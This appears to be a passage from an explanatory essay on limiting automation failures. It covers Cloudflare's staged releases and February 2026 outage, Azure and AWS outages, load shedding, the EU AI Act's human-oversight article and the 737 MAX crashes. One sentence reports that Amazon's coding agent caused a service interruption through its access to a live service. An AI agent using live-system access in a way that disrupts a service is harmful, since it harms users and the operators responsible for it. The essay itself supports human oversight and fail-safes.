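Practice shortens recovery. Engineers can also limit how much there is to recover, which was the aim of a plan at Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects many websites.

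The plan followed two outages, which Cloudflare describes in *Code Orange* (2025). On 18 November 2025, its network had serious trouble delivering traffic for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December, it failed for 25 minutes for 28% of the applications that use it. Cloudflare says the November outage was triggered by a bug in the program that generates a data file for detecting bots, and the December outage by a settings change that engineers made in a hurry to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability.

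Both changes reached data centres in hundreds of cities within seconds. Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of its customers, and automatically reversed a release if something looked wrong. It had not done this for settings and data files, because fast changes help it respond to attacks.

A staged release reduces the damage from a fault by exposing fewer people to it before it is detected. Suppose a bad change breaks the service for everyone it reaches, and software takes ten minutes to detect and undo it. If ten million users receive the change at once, they lose 100 million minutes of service in total, compared with one million if it goes to 1% of them first.

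Cloudflare also changed what its programs do when they receive bad data. In November, the bot detector crashed when it read the faulty file, and the network then stopped delivering the traffic that the detector should have checked. Now a program is supposed to keep using the last file that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If there isn't one, the program either lets traffic through unchecked or blocks it, depending on which does less harm. Letting a few bots through is better than taking a shop offline, but letting everyone past a login check would be much worse than locking everyone out.

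Failing stale conflicts with Bainbridge's advice that automated systems should fail obviously. A bot detector that runs on yesterday's file appears to work normally, but if the new files are still faulty three weeks later, it will be missing many new bots. The safeguard therefore needs an alarm that shows how old the file is. Without one, it hides a growing fault, much as the controller hid the tank's leak.

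### An outage caused by the cure

The plan's first serious test came while Cloudflare was still carrying it out, when one of the plan's own changes caused an outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a service for customers who bring their own blocks of internet addresses. When a customer wanted to remove a block, an employee had to do part of the work by hand. Cloudflare considered such manual steps risky and wrote a program to replace this one.

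The program was supposed to query a database for the blocks that were waiting for removal. A mistake in the query made the database return every block, and the program began deleting them all. Engineers had tested the steps a customer would follow, but not what happened when the program ran by itself.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17:56 | The program starts removing address blocks |
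| 18:13 | Cloudflare's engineers start responding to failures |
| 18:46 | An engineer stops the program |
| 19:19 | Cloudflare tells customers how to restore some blocks themselves |
| about 20:20 | About 800 of the 1,100 removed blocks are back |
| 23:03 | Engineers restore the last 300 |

The program removed about a quarter of the 4,306 blocks. At that rate, removing them all would have taken more than three hours, which gave people time to step in. Tuber and Trumic credit this pace with limiting the damage. However, the automatic monitoring that was supposed to stop a bad change did not yet cover this system, so a person had to stop the program.

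Stopping the program took 50 minutes, and repairing what it had done took more than four hours. (Tuber and Trumic's total is an hour too long; their own timeline matches the shorter figure in Control Plane's tracker.) The last 300 blocks took longest because the program had also deleted their settings, which Cloudflare had to send out again to every machine. Cloudflare was still building a system that could return everything to a saved, working state, which might have made most of those four hours of repair unnecessary.

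Cloudflare announced in the spring of 2026 that it had finished the plan and that the work would have prevented both of the 2025 outages. That is plausible, since the engineers designed the changes around those two failures, but for the same reason it is weak evidence that the changes will prevent the next one. The announcement gives better evidence that staged releases need not make a company slow. Cloudflare now runs separate copies of one important system for different groups of customers and updates them in turn, starting with those who don't pay, and it released changes to that system more than 50 times in a week.

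### When a staged release doesn't help

A staged release catches only faults that appear during the release. Microsoft's faulty fix in July would probably have passed any number of stages, because the defect caused no trouble until November.

The release system can also be the part that fails. ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* describes a case from September 2020, when many people could not log in to Microsoft's services. Microsoft normally tried each update on machines without customer data, then released it in four further stages over several days. A latent defect in the release system sent one update to every stage at once. Engineers knew within five minutes that something was wrong, but the automatic reversal failed because the release system's data was corrupted. They had to bypass the system and change the settings by hand, and finished about two and a half hours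 after the trouble began. Microsoft then repaired the reversal system and began rehearsing reversals more often.

Staged releases also slow down repairs. Microsoft wants to avoid another urgent fix that takes most of a week to spread, and IBTimes UK reports that the company aims to get urgent security fixes from detection to safe worldwide use within an hour. If a release has five stages, that leaves at most 12 minutes for each on average, even if detecting the problem and writing the fix take no time. Many faults take longer than that to appear. Cloudflare's hurried change in December 2025 shows the risk of skipping the stages. Skipping them makes more sense when a service is already down, because a bad fix can't do much further harm to users who have no service.

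### Limits on automatic responses

Bainbridge thought that automatic checks on people's actions should usually test an action's effect instead of prescribing its steps. The same principle works well for programs. A rule that no program may publish an empty address record would have stopped the AWS failure even if nobody knew about the race between two Enactors. A rule that no program may delete more than 2% of the address blocks in an hour would have stopped Cloudflare's failure after about 86 blocks. Tuber and Trumic propose a limit of this kind. Such rules protect against bugs that nobody has found yet, and their main drawback is that they sometimes block a large change that somebody intended.

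AWS's load balancers made its outage worse by removing working machines that had failed a health check, and AWS is adding a similar limit to them. A hypothetical service shows the limit's effect. It needs 70 of its 100 machines to answer all its requests, and 60 fail their health checks. The table gives the largest share of requests the service can then answer.

| | No limit | At most 20 machines removed |
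|---|---|---|
| The 60 machines really are broken | 57% | 50% |
| The machines are fine and the checks are wrong | 57% | 100% |

The limit keeps the service running when the checks are wrong, although it also means that some requests still go to broken machines when the checks are right, which lowers performance by a few percentage points. This tradeoff looks good because 60 machines rarely break independently at the same moment, so a mass failure reported by the checks is a reason to suspect the checks.

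Load shedding means turning away some requests so that the rest get an answer. Suppose ten groups of servers each run at 80% of capacity and three groups fail. If software sends all the users to the other seven, each group gets 114% of what it can handle and they may all collapse. If each group refuses the excess, the service still answers 87.5% of requests. Somebody has to decide beforehand which requests matter least. During its outage, AWS held back Lambda jobs that could wait so that programs needing an immediate answer could run. AWS now also plans to limit incoming work to part of EC2 based on queue length, so that the limiting begins before engineers have worked out what is wrong.

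Microsoft's plans after the November outage include load shedding and keeping traffic within geographic regions. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, the company will also make its failure zones smaller, divide up the capacity of its gateways and change what Teams traffic does when something fails. Windows Central expects no similar outages if Microsoft makes all these changes. That seems too optimistic, because the gateway already had failure zones and the barriers between them failed. Smaller zones help only if the barriers hold, and the best way to test the barriers is to overload a zone deliberately.

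The same outage is some evidence for keeping a second, separate route. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive moved to another gateway and recovered before Exchange Online, which could not move. But the second route needed enough spare capacity for them, and someone has to pay for that capacity even when it isn't being used.

Outsiders can't yet tell whether the changes at AWS and Microsoft work. Microsoft announced its plans only weeks ago. ITPro's *The AWS outage explained* describes another AWS outage, in May 2026, but that outage began with overheating in one data centre, so it didn't test the repairs from October. It affected one of the region's six zones, which suggests that the division into zones contained the failure, but it still disrupted trading on the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase for more than five hours. Keeping a failure inside one zone does little to help a customer whose own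 system can't run without that zone.

### Tools that work when nothing else does

Engineers also need to be able to reach the broken system. Cloudflare protects its own tools with its own security products, and in both 2025 outages this kept some employees from reaching what they needed to fix. Only a few people could use the emergency route, and it gave access to few tools. Microsoft's customers had a similar problem in 2020, when a login failure also kept them from reading the company's updates about it, because those updates required a login.

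Cloudflare reviewed its essential tools and built backup access routes to 18 important services. In April 2026 it held a drill with more than 200 employees, because a backup route is of little use to people who have never tried it. The drill shows that employees could practise using the routes, but not how they would cope if the whole network failed.

Attackers can use emergency access too, and it may be less well guarded than normal access. Facebook's strict security slowed its engineers in 2021, but it presumably keeps intruders out all year. A company can reduce this conflict by making emergency access easy to notice rather than hard to use, for example by alerting several managers whenever someone uses it.

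### Room to improvise

The measures so far mostly protect against problems that someone has already met or imagined, which Woods would call robustness. He uses "graceful extensibility" for a system's ability to keep working when the plan no longer fits. He argues that this requires people to notice early that their margin is running out, have something in reserve and be allowed to change how they work.

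An ambulance service might use software that sends the nearest free ambulance to each call. In a snowstorm, every ambulance is out and the queue of calls keeps growing. A dispatcher can free two ambulances by moving patients with sprained wrists into four-wheel-drive taxis, provided the dispatcher sees the queue early, has the taxi firm's number and may spend money without asking. If the software shows the queue only once it is an hour long, or the dispatcher has to wait for a manager's signature, the taxis are no help.

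Reserves of this kind are hard to keep. According to the law of stretched systems, managers will find a use for idle people and machines, and the owner usually bears only part of the losses from not having them in reserve. IBTimes Australia quotes an estimate that Microsoft's November outage cost the economy about $7 billion. If such an outage would otherwise happen once every ten years, a reserve that halved its frequency would be worth $350 million a year, but most of that benefit would go to Microsoft's customers. One practical solution is to give the reserve useful work that can wait. For example, a hospital might have senior nurses who teach on normal days and treat patients in an emergency.

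Freedom to depart from the plan can also make things worse. The company that ran the Marshall pipeline required operators to shut the line down if they couldn't explain abnormal readings within ten minutes, but American investigators found that staff had not followed this rule. The case suggests giving people more freedom to stop a process than to keep it running, and requiring a second opinion before a restart. That opinion has to come from someone who doesn't share the first person's assumptions, because the pipeline operators asked their supervisors, who reached the same wrong conclusion.

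Requiring a second person's approval can also slow recovery. Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to running systems after its coding agent's access to a live service led to an interruption. The rule should prevent some disasters caused by AI or human mistakes. But if a service fails at night when only one engineer is awake, the rule would delay the repair unless it has an emergency exception.

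The evidence for graceful extensibility consists largely of case studies like those of aircraft carriers and hospitals. They show that people keep systems going by improvising, but not how much reserve or freedom is enough, so they are of little use to a manager who has to justify the cost of two extra engineers.

### A person in charge by law

Lawmakers often try to make automation safe by requiring that a person oversee it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness and AI used as a safety component in running electricity, water or critical digital infrastructure. Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

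- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system in a safe state

Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and power supply, and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

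The list is better than simply requiring a "human in the loop", and it covers several of the obstacles that Bainbridge described. But it does not require regular practice or set a minimum time for each decision. A bank employee who reviews 400 loan decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. She may have the authority to reverse any of them but no way to tell which are wrong. She could probably do more good by watching the overall results, where she might notice, for example, that refusals in one district had doubled since the last update.

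Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, show that formal control may be of little use in an emergency. The Act would not have applied, but any overseer could be in the pilots' position. An automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed, so the first crew could hardly have understood what was happening. The second crew knew about it and followed the new procedure by switching off the motor that MCAS used and trying to turn a wheel by hand instead. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the wheel far enough. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

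The second crew had the authority to intervene, the relevant information and a working off switch, but no way to undo what the automation had already done. Cloudflare's engineers also faced more than four hours of repairs after they stopped their program in February, but they had time to make them. Article 14's "safe state" requirement is therefore its most demanding. It is easy to meet for a program that ranks job applicants but very hard for one that balances a power grid.

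### Shutting down, or doing without

If a process can be put into a safe state with little disruption, a person may not need to take over. Bainbridge advised shutting such processes down automatically. Knight Capital's trading software lost nearly $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. An automatic limit that stopped trading after a loss of $5 million would have ended the episode in about half a minute, and the firm could then have looked for the fault with its market position frozen. Automatic shutdowns will occasionally be unnecessary, which for a trading firm means some lost business.

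People can shut down a process themselves if it will stay stable for several minutes while they think. If a response needs more steps than a person can complete in the time available, Bainbridge would automate some of them and leave the rest to a well-practised operator.

Sometimes it is better to switch off the automation and keep the service running. AWS disabled the programs that manage DynamoDB's addresses worldwide until it had fixed them, although it did not explain how it would update the addresses in the meantime. Any company that wants this option needs a simpler method, and has to use it now and then to be sure it still works. Some British health staff could go back to paper during the Microsoft outage because they still knew how to run a clinic that way.

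A simpler system is also worth considering before automating. A village clinic with forty appointments a day can keep them in a spreadsheet and print the list each evening. An online booking service would save the receptionist perhaps an hour a day, but it would depend on a login service, a payment company and a data centre that nobody at the clinic can repair. A hospital with 4,000 appointments a day can't manage with a spreadsheet, but it can still print its list each evening.
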